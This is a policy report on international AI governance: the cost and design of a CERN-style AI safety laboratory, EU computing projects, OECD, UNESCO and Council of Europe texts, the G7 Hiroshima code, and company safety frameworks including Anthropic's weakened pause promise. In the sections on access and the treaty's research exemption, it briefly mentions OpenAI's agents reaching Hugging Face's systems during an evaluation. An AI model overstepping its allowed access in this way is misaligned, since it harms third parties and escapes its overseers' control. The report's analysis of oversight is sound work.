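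The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* puts the cost of a European version at €30–35 billion over its first three years. That is several times CERN's budget, but only about 2% of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. Belfield's estimate for staying at the frontier is much higher. He writes that if costs keep rising as they have, the data centre for a leading model in 2030 could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

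A safety laboratory that studied existing models instead of training its own would cost much less. If each of its 500 researchers used as much agent computing as the median OpenAI researcher did in October, about $600,000 a year at list prices, computing would cost $300 million a year. If salaries, engineers and buildings cost the same again, the total would be about $600 million a year. The total would rise to a little over $3 billion if every researcher used as much computing as those at OpenAI's 90th percentile. Experiments on the internal workings of large models would need dedicated chips, at additional cost.

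These assumptions are crude, but they put the cost of a safety laboratory in the same range as CERN's. Governments have paid for science on that scale for decades, so cost is a much weaker objection to a safety laboratory than to one that trains frontier models.

### Access, secrecy and recruitment

A well-funded safety laboratory could still be unable to study the models that matter most. Ho and colleagues point out that some research, including much of the work on evaluations, needs only the ability to send a model prompts. But interpretability research requires the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who obtains those can copy the model. Ho and colleagues suggest that interpretability researchers may not need the latest models.

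That reply is still fairly convincing, because researchers can now download capable open-weight models without asking a company. But it doesn't address questions about what happens inside a developer, such as how far OpenAI's training methods contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

An international laboratory would start with no more power over companies than Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests unreleased models when their developers agree. A law requiring developers to give the laboratory access to their models would change this. Since most of the leading developers are American, a US law would do more to secure access than an agreement signed by many other governments.

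Secrecy conflicts with the openness that people admire in CERN, where about 12,000 researchers from more than 70 countries work together. Belfield writes that protecting models from hostile states could involve intrusive vetting, limits on foreign travel, and work in windowless rooms without personal devices. The Centre for Future Generations proposes several levels of security, with openness wherever it is responsible. A safety laboratory could do this fairly easily by studying open-weight models in public and keeping a small secure site for other models. A laboratory that trained frontier models would do most of its important work at the secure site.

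Strict security would also make it harder to recruit people who already have well-paid alternatives. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 private research laboratories founded within two years, which together raised $23 billion. One of them, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $8 billion.

These laboratories show that prominent researchers will leave large companies for the freedom to pursue long-term questions. A public laboratory could also offer that freedom, but not shares that might make them rich. It would probably do better to recruit academics who lack computing power than to bid for the companies' senior staff. Recruiting academics would also reduce the risk of depleting the developers' safety teams.

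### Military use and the race

CERN could easily renounce military work because particle collisions have little to do with weapons, but AI safety research is harder to separate from military use. Researchers testing whether a model can attack a power grid have to get it to try in a simulation, and their methods would interest any army. Even if a founding treaty forbade military projects, members could still use the laboratory's published research for military purposes. The laboratory could share the most dangerous methods only with the developers who could fix the problem, but this would make it less open.

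Belfield's partnership would exclude China and rely on American national security agencies to protect its computing clusters. He thinks it could still reassure China, because having many partners would make it hard to hide a training run or prepare a surprise attack, and because it could share redacted safety tests. This might calm fears of a sudden move, but it would do much less to address China's likely objection to the partnership's purpose, which is to keep the United States and its allies ahead.

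A laboratory that trains frontier models may become another competitor in the race to build them. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* argues that Europe cannot rely on foreign, profit-driven companies to make AI safe. This is a good argument for publicly funded AI safety research, but a weaker one for training another frontier model. Researchers do need to train models to answer safety questions about the training process, but they can often start with small ones.

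A more radical reply is that a joint project could replace its competitors. Belfield would do this gradually by directing chips to the project. The literature review *International AI Institutions* describes a stronger version by Miotti, in which a multilateral consortium would run the world's only advanced AI facility and a global moratorium would stop everyone else from training models above a set limit. It also describes an earlier plan by Daniel Dewey for an international monopoly on hazardous AI development, which Dewey admitted might be politically intractable. Both plans resemble the American Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international authority a monopoly over nuclear activities but was never adopted.

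A monopoly would end the race if everyone accepted it, but it would give one organisation enormous power. Belfield acknowledges this and calls for oversight by Congress and the courts, but notes that only four or five large companies could operate at the frontier in 2024 anyway. The more immediate problem is that, until the other developers joined or stopped, the partnership would be one more frontier project, with several governments behind it. A laboratory that only studied existing models would avoid this problem, although companies might use some of its findings to build more capable products.

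### What governments have funded

As of early December 2026, no group of governments appears to have funded an international laboratory for frontier safety research. The European Union has used CERN's name for a plan to build computing centres instead. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI", according to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*. The Decoder's *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era* reports that she announced €20 billion for four computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips. The Commission now calls such centres gigafactories.

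The Commission has since invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, with up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. However, Tiền Phong's *7 siêu nhà máy AI trị giá hơn 30 tỷ euro* reports that the Commission can commit only about €1 billion under its current budget. The rest depends on a budget that member states are still negotiating. The first centres should open in mid-2028.

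Private consortia will pay the running costs and sell computing services. The EU and participating states will provide public money in return for a share of the computing power, which they can pass on to researchers. Europe would therefore get large shared machines, as at CERN, but no common research programme.

The EU is also supporting a single frontier model. A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won a competition to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. EuroHPC JU, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, offered the winner up to 2.5% of its computing capacity for one year (EuroHPC JU, 2026). CERN itself has turned to a company, the French developer Mistral, for a large model of particle collisions. The two signed a statement of intent in October,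 with no published budget, Marchandon reports in *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*.

The closest thing to an international laboratory is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched in Paris on 2 December. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* describes a non-profit laboratory that will hire researchers, choose projects and allocate computing power among those projects. A consortium of the participating states will be its shareholder. The French presidency values the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners have promised money, computing time and engineering help worth about €800 million over five years. The founding partners include the American chip maker AMD and the German technology company Schwarz Digits.

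The seven governments are still considering whether to provide 100 million hours of processor time a year for five years. That would be enough to run about 11,400 processors continuously, roughly a ninth of the number the EU first planned for a single gigafactory. According to Libnanews, the value of those hours will depend on whether researchers can use enough processors at once for the most demanding experiments.

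EFAI plans to research models of the physical world, new training methods, simulation and tools for scientific discovery. IO+'s *Europe's $1B AI bet* (2026) reports that AMI Labs, a Paris start-up, has raised $1.03 billion to work on models of the physical world, so EFAI will have to compete with it for researchers in its own city. Safety is not among the announced directions, but the laboratory's leaders will decide on the first programmes. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* reports that work should begin in 2027, which gives the seven governments some time to ask for safety research before the money and computing power are allocated.

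## Principles and treaties from the OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe

Governments have found it easier to agree on how people should build and use AI than to pay for joint research on it. Since 2019, the OECD and UNESCO (the UN's organisation for education, science and culture) have each issued principles, the Council of Europe has opened a treaty for signature, and the G7 has added a code of conduct for companies. These texts contain few detailed instructions for frontier developers, but some of their wording now appears in binding law.

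### The OECD's principles and its definition of AI

The OECD adopted five AI principles in May 2019. Under the first four, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent enough for people to challenge its results, and be robust and safe. Under the fifth, the people and organisations behind AI should be accountable for it. The OECD also made five recommendations to governments, which include funding research and preparing workers for change. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society did the preparatory work, but governments adopted the final text.

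A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. According to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), all 38 OECD members, ten other states and the EU have adopted the OECD text itself. The text is not legally binding.

The OECD's definition of an AI system has probably affected the law more than any of its principles have. The 2019 version described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have defined. This suits a program that scores loan applications, but it suits a chatbot less well, because a chatbot writes text, which is not obviously any of those three things, and much of its behaviour comes from patterns in its training data rather than a goal that somebody wrote down.

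In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system. The new version adds "content" to the list of outputs, allows objectives to be implicit, and makes inference central, meaning that the system works out from its input how to produce an output.

The EU was writing its AI Act at the time. The European Commission's 2021 draft had defined AI as software built with any technique on an attached list, which included ordinary statistical methods. Legislators dropped the list and adopted most of the OECD's new wording. The treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius follows the OECD's wording even more closely.

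| | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | Council of Europe treaty, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" |
| Inference from input | Not mentioned | Required | Required | Required |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus content | The same, plus content | The same, plus content |
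| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels" | Systems vary | "designed to operate with varying levels" | Systems vary |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | Not mentioned | Systems vary | A system "may exhibit" it | Systems vary |

Inference is the most important of these elements in practice. The AI Act covers a program that learns from past cases which tax returns to audit, but not a payroll program that applies tax rates typed in by an accountant, because the payroll program does not infer anything.

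The OECD timed the revision of its AI definition partly to help the EU's negotiators, so the EU's needs helped shape the international wording that the EU then adopted. Hoxtell's interviews suggest that companies following the treaty negotiations also asked for a narrow definition in line with the OECD's, to avoid conflicting obligations. A shared definition would save them from having to work out separately for each market which of their products count as AI.

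However, the OECD's definition, which helped to separate AI from other software, matters less for frontier developers than for most other companies, because models such as OpenAI's are clearly AI. The AI Act's duties for the makers of such models depend on a separate concept, the "general-purpose AI model", which EU legislators had to define themselves. They also had to decide which models were powerful enough to need special rules.

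### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. A group of 24 experts from different regions wrote the first draft, and governments then negotiated the text. It now applies to all 194 members, about four times as many states as have adopted the OECD's principles.

UNESCO's recommendation covers more ground than the OECD's, including gender, culture, education and the environment. It is also firmer in places. For example, it says nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China adopted it despite having built one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems, so adoption is a poor guide to what a government will do.

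UNESCO deliberately left AI undefined because any definition would have to change with the technology. It was right about this, since the OECD revised its own definition two years later. But legislators need to say which products a law covers, and UNESCO's text gives them no definition to use. This is one reason the OECD's text has been easier to turn into law.

Most African, Asian and Latin American states do not belong to the OECD. At UNESCO they could propose amendments and take part in the decision, whereas a non-member that adopts the OECD's principles mostly accepts what others have agreed. The United States was not a member of UNESCO in 2021. It rejoined in 2023, but announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026. UNESCO therefore has broader participation than the OECD but less influence over the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

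UNESCO follows up with readiness assessments, which dozens of countries have begun or completed. A national team answers a long questionnaire about the country's laws, society, economy, education and technical infrastructure, and a report then recommends changes. A government might learn, for instance, that its welfare ministry uses software to detect fraud but that no agency has the staff to check the software for errors. Chile drew on its assessment when it updated its national AI policy in 2024.

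These assessments may be the most useful thing UNESCO does on AI, because they give a ministry a list of specific things to fix. But they assess governments rather than developers, so a country could act on every recommendation and still have no influence over how Anthropic or Google trains the models its citizens use.

### How governments negotiated the treaty

The Council of Europe's member states made AI a priority in July 2019. A first committee studied the options and recommended a binding treaty, and a second began drafting one in 2022. Hoxtell, who interviewed people involved, describes a choice between a strict treaty with few parties and a looser one with many. Most governments, including several large EU members, preferred the looser one.

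The European Commission and the United States dominated the treaty talks. The Commission wanted to avoid a conflict between the treaty and the unfinished AI Act, and it deliberately slowed the negotiations until EU governments gave it a mandate in November 2022. Serious bargaining began only the following spring. *Regulating AI from Europe* (Presno Linera and Meuwese, 2025) notes that the Act and the treaty reached their final form at almost the same time, in summer 2024.

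The hardest question was whether the treaty should cover private companies. The Commission wanted companies covered unless a state opted out. The American negotiators would accept binding rules only for public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, since Congress had not agreed on anything broader. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position, and the treaty largely adopted it, although the United States is not a member of the Council of Europe and had no vote.

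On national security, it was the Americans who wanted the treaty to cover more, partly because a government that abuses human rights would then find it harder to join. The Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU states had just insisted on keeping security out of the AI Act, and the treaty ended up with an exemption. Each side removed the part that would have caused it trouble at home, so it is misleading to describe the final text as a strict European proposal that the Americans weakened.

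China, India and Russia did not take part. The 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry could attend the plenary meetings, but governments excluded them from the drafting group and classified its documents. Campaigners did win a requirement for states to assess the effects of AI on human rights.

The companies, which included Meta, Microsoft and IBM, said fairly little. They had realised early on that the treaty would put no new direct obligations on them, and fewer of them came to the plenaries after a consolidated draft appeared in July 2023. They had no need to argue for an outcome that the American delegation was already securing, so counting their interventions would be a poor way to measure corporate influence. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly regretted that the treaty did not cover public and private actors equally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe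 Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

### What the treaty requires

A state that joins the Council of Europe's AI treaty must ensure that a person refused housing benefit by a city's AI system, for example, can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to a competent authority. The state must also have procedures for identifying and reducing the risks of such systems, including testing them before first use "where appropriate", and must consider whether to ban some uses. An independent body must oversee compliance with these obligations, and the state must report on its progress within two years of joining.

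The parties will meet in a Conference of the Parties, which can recommend how to interpret the treaty and help settle disputes, but can't fine anyone or overrule a government. The treaty applies existing human rights to AI and creates no new ones. Hoxtell still thinks it could be useful to judges, who could consult it when applying human rights law to an automated decision.

Each state can either apply the treaty's main obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks they create. It must declare its choice and can change it at any time. Hoxtell calls this an opt-in, and The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI* calls it a "get-out clause". Both descriptions are a little too harsh, because a state must address the risks whichever option it chooses. But the treaty sets no minimum for the other measures, so a government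 that wanted to do very little could probably defend its choice.

Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a Dutch government record of the treaty's status, lists three declarations so far on how the treaty will apply to companies. Norway will apply the main obligations to them, and Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will apply the obligations through the AI Act, which already binds companies, so the treaty adds little to what a developer has to do in the EU.

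Frontier developers benefit most from the treaty's exemption for research and development on systems "not yet made available for use". The exemption does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It is unclear whether a model counts as unavailable if a company's own staff use it for research before release, as Anthropic's do. The attack on Hugging Face would be a good test of the exemption's limits, because OpenAI's agents reached another company's systems during an evaluation. A lawyer would still have to argue that this put somebody's rights at risk, perhaps the privacy of Hugging Face's users.

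This was deliberate. Campaigners had asked for binding international obligations that covered early research, but most governments preferred not to regulate it. By Hoxtell's account, they resisted because they feared stifling innovation. They kept only a duty to exchange relevant information, including about risks that have arisen in research.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is not yet in force. Signing it expresses support, but only ratification fully binds a state. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, and the EU completed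 its ratification on 15 May.

At least five signatories must ratify the treaty, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, according to LexBlog. The EU is not a Council member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The EU signed on behalf of its 27 member states, so none of them is listed as a separate signatory. Unless more countries sign, the three must come from the 15 other Council members that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland, Britain and Albania.

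Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino, with a combined population of under 600,000, could together meet the threshold for bringing the treaty into force. That would have legal effect, but it would not change anything for the developers in California.

The delay is not unusual either. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime had the same ratification threshold and took about 31 months from opening for signature to entry into force. If the four missing ratifications all arrived in December 2026, the AI treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027, after almost the same time. The Budapest Convention later attracted many countries outside Europe, but it helps police forces obtain electronic evidence from one another, so each state benefits in practice from the others' membership. The AI treaty offers less of that kind of exchange, so its membership may not grow as much.

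Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) discusses two explanations for the slow pace of ratification. The required parliamentary votes and legal reviews may simply take time. Governments may also be wary of the Conference of the Parties, whose interpretations could gradually narrow their freedom to regulate AI. The article draws on Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer who calls the treaty "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of binding law but so far works mainly as a way for governments to show what they support. A signatory must still avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, so signing commits a government to slightly more than a declaration does.

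Governments have a reason to ratify the treaty quickly, because the first parties will decide how much each state has to disclose and whether campaigners can take part. The Conference will adopt these rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Hoxtell judges American ratification highly unlikely under Donald Trump, although American negotiators shaped the treaty more than almost anyone else.

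### The Hiroshima code and the reports built on it

The G7 addressed companies more directly in its voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct, published in October 2023 under Japan's chairmanship. The code lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, including testing models before release, watching for misuse afterwards, reporting publicly on what the models can and can't do, protecting them from theft, and helping people recognise AI-generated content.

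Two of the actions concern research agendas. Companies should prioritise research that reduces risks, and AI that helps with problems such as climate change and disease. But the code does not specify what share of a company's staff or compute this requires. A developer that raised its share from 2% to 3% could claim to follow the code, as could one that had always devoted 10%.

In February 2025 the OECD launched a process for reporting on the code. Companies answer the same questions under seven headings, including how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, whose answers were published in April 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta, xAI or any of the leading Chinese developers. Japanese firms formed the largest national group, probably partly because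 the Japanese government supported the process.

The OECD's analysis of these reports, published that September, found that larger companies generally described more elaborate ways of testing for risks. Many organisations described red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Methods for marking AI-generated content were still at an early stage and used mostly by the largest firms.

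The process is useful because companies answer the same questions, so a reader can see who has left something out. Its main weakness is that nobody checks the answers. Two developers might both write that outside experts try to misuse their models before release, when one hired three people for two days and the other hired 50 for two months. Unless the questions require such numbers, the reports will look alike. The analysis also covers only organisations that chose to report, which are probably more careful than those that did not, or at least better at completing reports.

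### Whether such texts are too general to matter

Arguably, these principles and treaties don't help engineers make specific decisions. If a new model refuses 98% of requests for help with cyberattacks, its developer can't determine whether that is enough to release it from the OECD's principle that AI should be robust and safe, or from the Council of Europe treaty's requirement for testing where appropriate. The companies' own safety frameworks, which tie particular safeguards to particular capabilities, are much closer to the level of detail engineers need.

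Supporters usually defend general texts as a basis for more specific ones. Renaissance Numérique's *Is international AI governance achievable?* (2024) describes the work of the OECD, UNESCO and the G7 as "normative building blocks". The OECD's definition is the best example, since its wording now appears in a law that carries large fines. Shared wording also helps regulators in different countries compare their rules.

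This reply is right about compatibility but is often overstated. The Commission had proposed the AI Act, with its own definition, more than two years before the OECD revised its text. The EU would almost certainly have regulated AI without the OECD's help, though it gained a better definition that other countries were more likely to share. With the treaty, the influence ran mostly from the AI Act to the international text. Hoxtell finds that the Commission brought many of the Act's ideas into the negotiations, including obligations that grow with risk. International texts can therefore spread the ideas in an existing law as well as prepare the way for a new one.

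Agreement on general principles can also hide disagreement about what to do. Natorski cites a 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues, which found five principles that recurred across AI guidelines, including transparency, fairness and privacy. The guidelines differed substantially in how they interpreted those principles and proposed to carry them out. For example, one company may take transparency to mean publishing test results, while another takes it to mean telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot.

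There is little direct evidence that principles change behaviour, and what exists is not encouraging. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers a series of ethical dilemmas from their field. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and found no significant difference in their decisions. The experiment suggests that showing engineers a list of principles achieves little by itself, but it used short written scenarios, so it provides little evidence about codes that managers enforce or customers demand.

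Companies have not always kept commitments they made themselves. Renaissance Numérique notes that large online platforms failed to deliver on fact-checking commitments they had made in the EU, and concludes that sanctions may become necessary. The Hiroshima reports can't show whether AI developers behave differently, because the four frontier developers that reported had published safety policies before the first round. To find out, the OECD would need to repeat its questions every year, ask for figures such as the number of days spent on outside testing, and check whether companies that report improve faster than those that don't. Meta and xAI would be a useful comparison group as long as they don't take part.

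## Frontier safety frameworks, from company policy to law

Safety frameworks, which tie a developer's safeguards to what its models can do, began as voluntary company policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Competitors adopted the idea, governments asked more companies to do the same, and legislators in Europe and America wrote it into their rules. Soon afterwards, Anthropic dropped the most demanding promise in its own framework.

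### How a framework works

A framework consists mainly of if-then commitments. The developer describes a dangerous capability before any of its models has it, and promises to have certain safeguards ready if a model acquires it. The developer can then delay expensive precautions until a model requires them, and its staff can debate those precautions well before a launch.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets its threshold for chemical and biological weapons at a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

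To find out whether a model has reached the threshold, Anthropic starts with quick tests of biological knowledge. Models used to fail these tests, which was reassuring because a model that failed could hardly help anyone much. Anthropic's models now pass most of them, but this doesn't show that they have reached the threshold, since answering questions about a pathogen is much easier than growing one. The company therefore supported a large laboratory trial. According to Anthropic (2026), the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

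A trial could be inconclusive. Suppose 20 novices have the model's help and 20 have only the internet, and six in the first group complete the task compared with three in the second. The model may have doubled the first group's chances of success, or the difference may be due to luck.

The threshold triggers a set of safeguards that Anthropic calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Automatic filters screen what users ask and what the model answers, with exemptions for trusted users. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the filters, and it protects the model's weights against theft. It applied these safeguards to the relevant models in May 2025, although it had not established that any of them had passed the threshold.

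In this case uncertainty led to more protection, but Anthropic could be cautious because, by its own account, the safeguards came at a reasonable cost. A framework is much harder to follow when the required safeguard is very expensive or does not exist yet, so that the only way to comply is to stop.

### From three companies to the Seoul commitments

After Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework. All three were public before the Seoul summit of May 2024. Anthropic says its policy encouraged the other two. The order of events makes this plausible, but both companies had safety staff who might have written something similar anyway.

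METR, which later assessed Anthropic's research, was one of two organisations outside the developers that helped make these documents common practice. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the three frameworks and set out their shared elements, with excerpts. A company without a framework could use it as a guide to what one should contain. METR also keeps a public list of companies' published policies, so anyone can see which companies have not published one.

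The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, has published technical reports on how to implement such frameworks. Its members seem to keep promises better than other companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on earlier pledges, made to the American government in 2023 and 2024. The Forum's six members all scored at least 66%, while the other ten companies scored 60% or less and averaged about 41%. But companies that signed the pledges earlier also tended to score higher. The Forum may have improved its members' conduct, or companies that already took the pledges seriously may have been more likely to join.

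At the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu from China and Mistral from France. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. Four more companies joined later.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, kept the thresholds, tests and safeguards that were the main features of the companies' frameworks. Signatories also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below their thresholds. The commitments went further than a typical company policy by asking signatories to explain how they had chosen their thresholds and what part outsiders had in assessing the risks.

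But each company chose its own thresholds, with help from its home government "as appropriate". Another provision allows companies' approaches, as set out in all eight paragraphs of the commitments, to evolve, provided the companies explain the changes in public. The promise to stop is in the fourth paragraph, so under a literal reading a signatory could abandon it without breaking the agreement, as long as it gave its reasons. A stricter reading would let companies change their methods of managing risk but not the promise itself, and no court or agency is responsible for deciding between the two.

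Governments meant to take over part of this work. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' pledge in 2024 but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it, Tech Monitor reported. Two years after the summit, the UN's scientific panel found that developers were still choosing their own thresholds.

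The idea has also reached institutions led by China. The World Internet Conference recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance where the consequences of a failure could be widespread and hard to reverse, test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, and keep the means to shut a system down. One contributor, the Chinese developer MiniMax, had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework by late 2025.

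### How far the companies kept their word

The simplest test is whether a signatory published a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that twelve did and eight, including all three Chinese signatories, did not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names only six that did not. IBM and Samsung, which also signed at Seoul, are on neither its list of companies that published nor its list of those that did not, and adding them gives eight.

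Publishing a document was the easiest of the companies' commitments. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, checked the 16 original signatories when the deadline passed in February 2025. It found that most, including Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every component of their commitments, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

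Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 published frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

These scores are very low, but the benchmark was deliberately ambitious and the other industries had decades to develop their methods. A more useful figure is the 54% that a company would score by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. That is three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal without inventing new practices.

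The frameworks say very little about how companies would look for unidentified kinds of danger, and none scored above 10% on that. They are also vague about the maximum risk a company would accept, mostly using words such as "severe" and "acceptable", and every company scored below 25% on this subject. Ideally, a framework would state the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given size, how to tell when a model approaches that level, and how well the safeguards must then work. For example, it might say that once a model raises novices' success rate at a hazardous task above 5%, its filters must stop at least 999 of every 1,000 attempts to get such help, and an outsider could check both numbers.

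Stelling and colleagues graded only the texts, so a high score does not prove that a company does what it wrote. A company could also do more than it published. They cite xAI as an example of poor conduct because it released its Grok 4 model without reporting its test results, after committing to share them. An early draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version left out the specific thresholds.

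The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also covers companies' conduct. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. Frameworks are one of the six subjects graded. The table shows those grades next to the earlier scores for companies that signed at Seoul.

| Company | Text of its framework, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Grade for safety frameworks, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
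|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | None published | D- |
| Mistral | None published | F |

The two assessments agree on most of the ranking despite their different methods, though neither assessor is entirely detached. SaferAI, which produced the 2025 scores, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that several of its reviewers share that concern. They include Stuart Russell, who also helped direct the Singapore meetings.

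Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add whatever safety controls they need. The complaint is reasonable for some of the indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral had no framework 17 months after the deadline it had accepted. Meta has also released open-weight models, and it has published a framework.

The frameworks also contain little about who can overrule people who want to release a model. The Institute's report recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override its safety advisers, and finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision.

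### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its first policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic said that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. The promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It began as a provision for extreme emergencies, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, widened it so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent ones. But this was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise as binding.

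The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment only for models it calls highly capable, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It promises this in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, unless it loses its lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety, and Anthropic will wait until it can match them.

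A situation between these two, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless, seems most likely because so little separates the leading American developers. The policy contains no commitment to delay in that case.

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will no longer be able to do research on the most advanced models. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

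Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act. But ambiguous test results did not give a clear warning, and the American government became more interested in competition than in safety. Finally, a single company may be unable to implement some of the safeguards that the old policy pointed towards. Anthropic cites a study by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

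Williams and Freund add that a company has an incentive not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so means an expensive pause. Companies could, in principle, report more honestly under a policy without the pause.

Critics reply that a commitment means little if a company drops it once it becomes hard to keep. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such commitments by developers as worthless. In its report, the Institute asks Anthropic to reverse the change.

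Losing the signal that a pause would send may be more serious than losing the pause. As Williams and Freund point out, if Anthropic had stopped training because it thought its next model too dangerous, governments would have found that hard to ignore. If a company reported that the risk was too high but kept training, that would probably cause much less alarm. They also argue that a company that blames a lack of collective action should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei's call for legislation in November partly meets that criticism.

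Although some parts of the policy became weaker, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must cover models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risks. It also sets public goals for its safety research. If it relies on competitors' conduct to justify going ahead, its board and a separate trust must approve. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and has important redactions, and Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply.

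The new policy also moved protection against theft by foreign states from Anthropic's commitments to its recommendations for the industry. It removed a threshold for models that could replace an entry-level researcher, and the promise to show that Anthropic had made their risks acceptable. Anthropic issued three further versions by 26 May, and by summer it had an early-warning threshold for automated research.

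The Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or voided promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Anthropic cannot have started all of this, because Stelling and colleagues had already found commitments that weakened before its revision.

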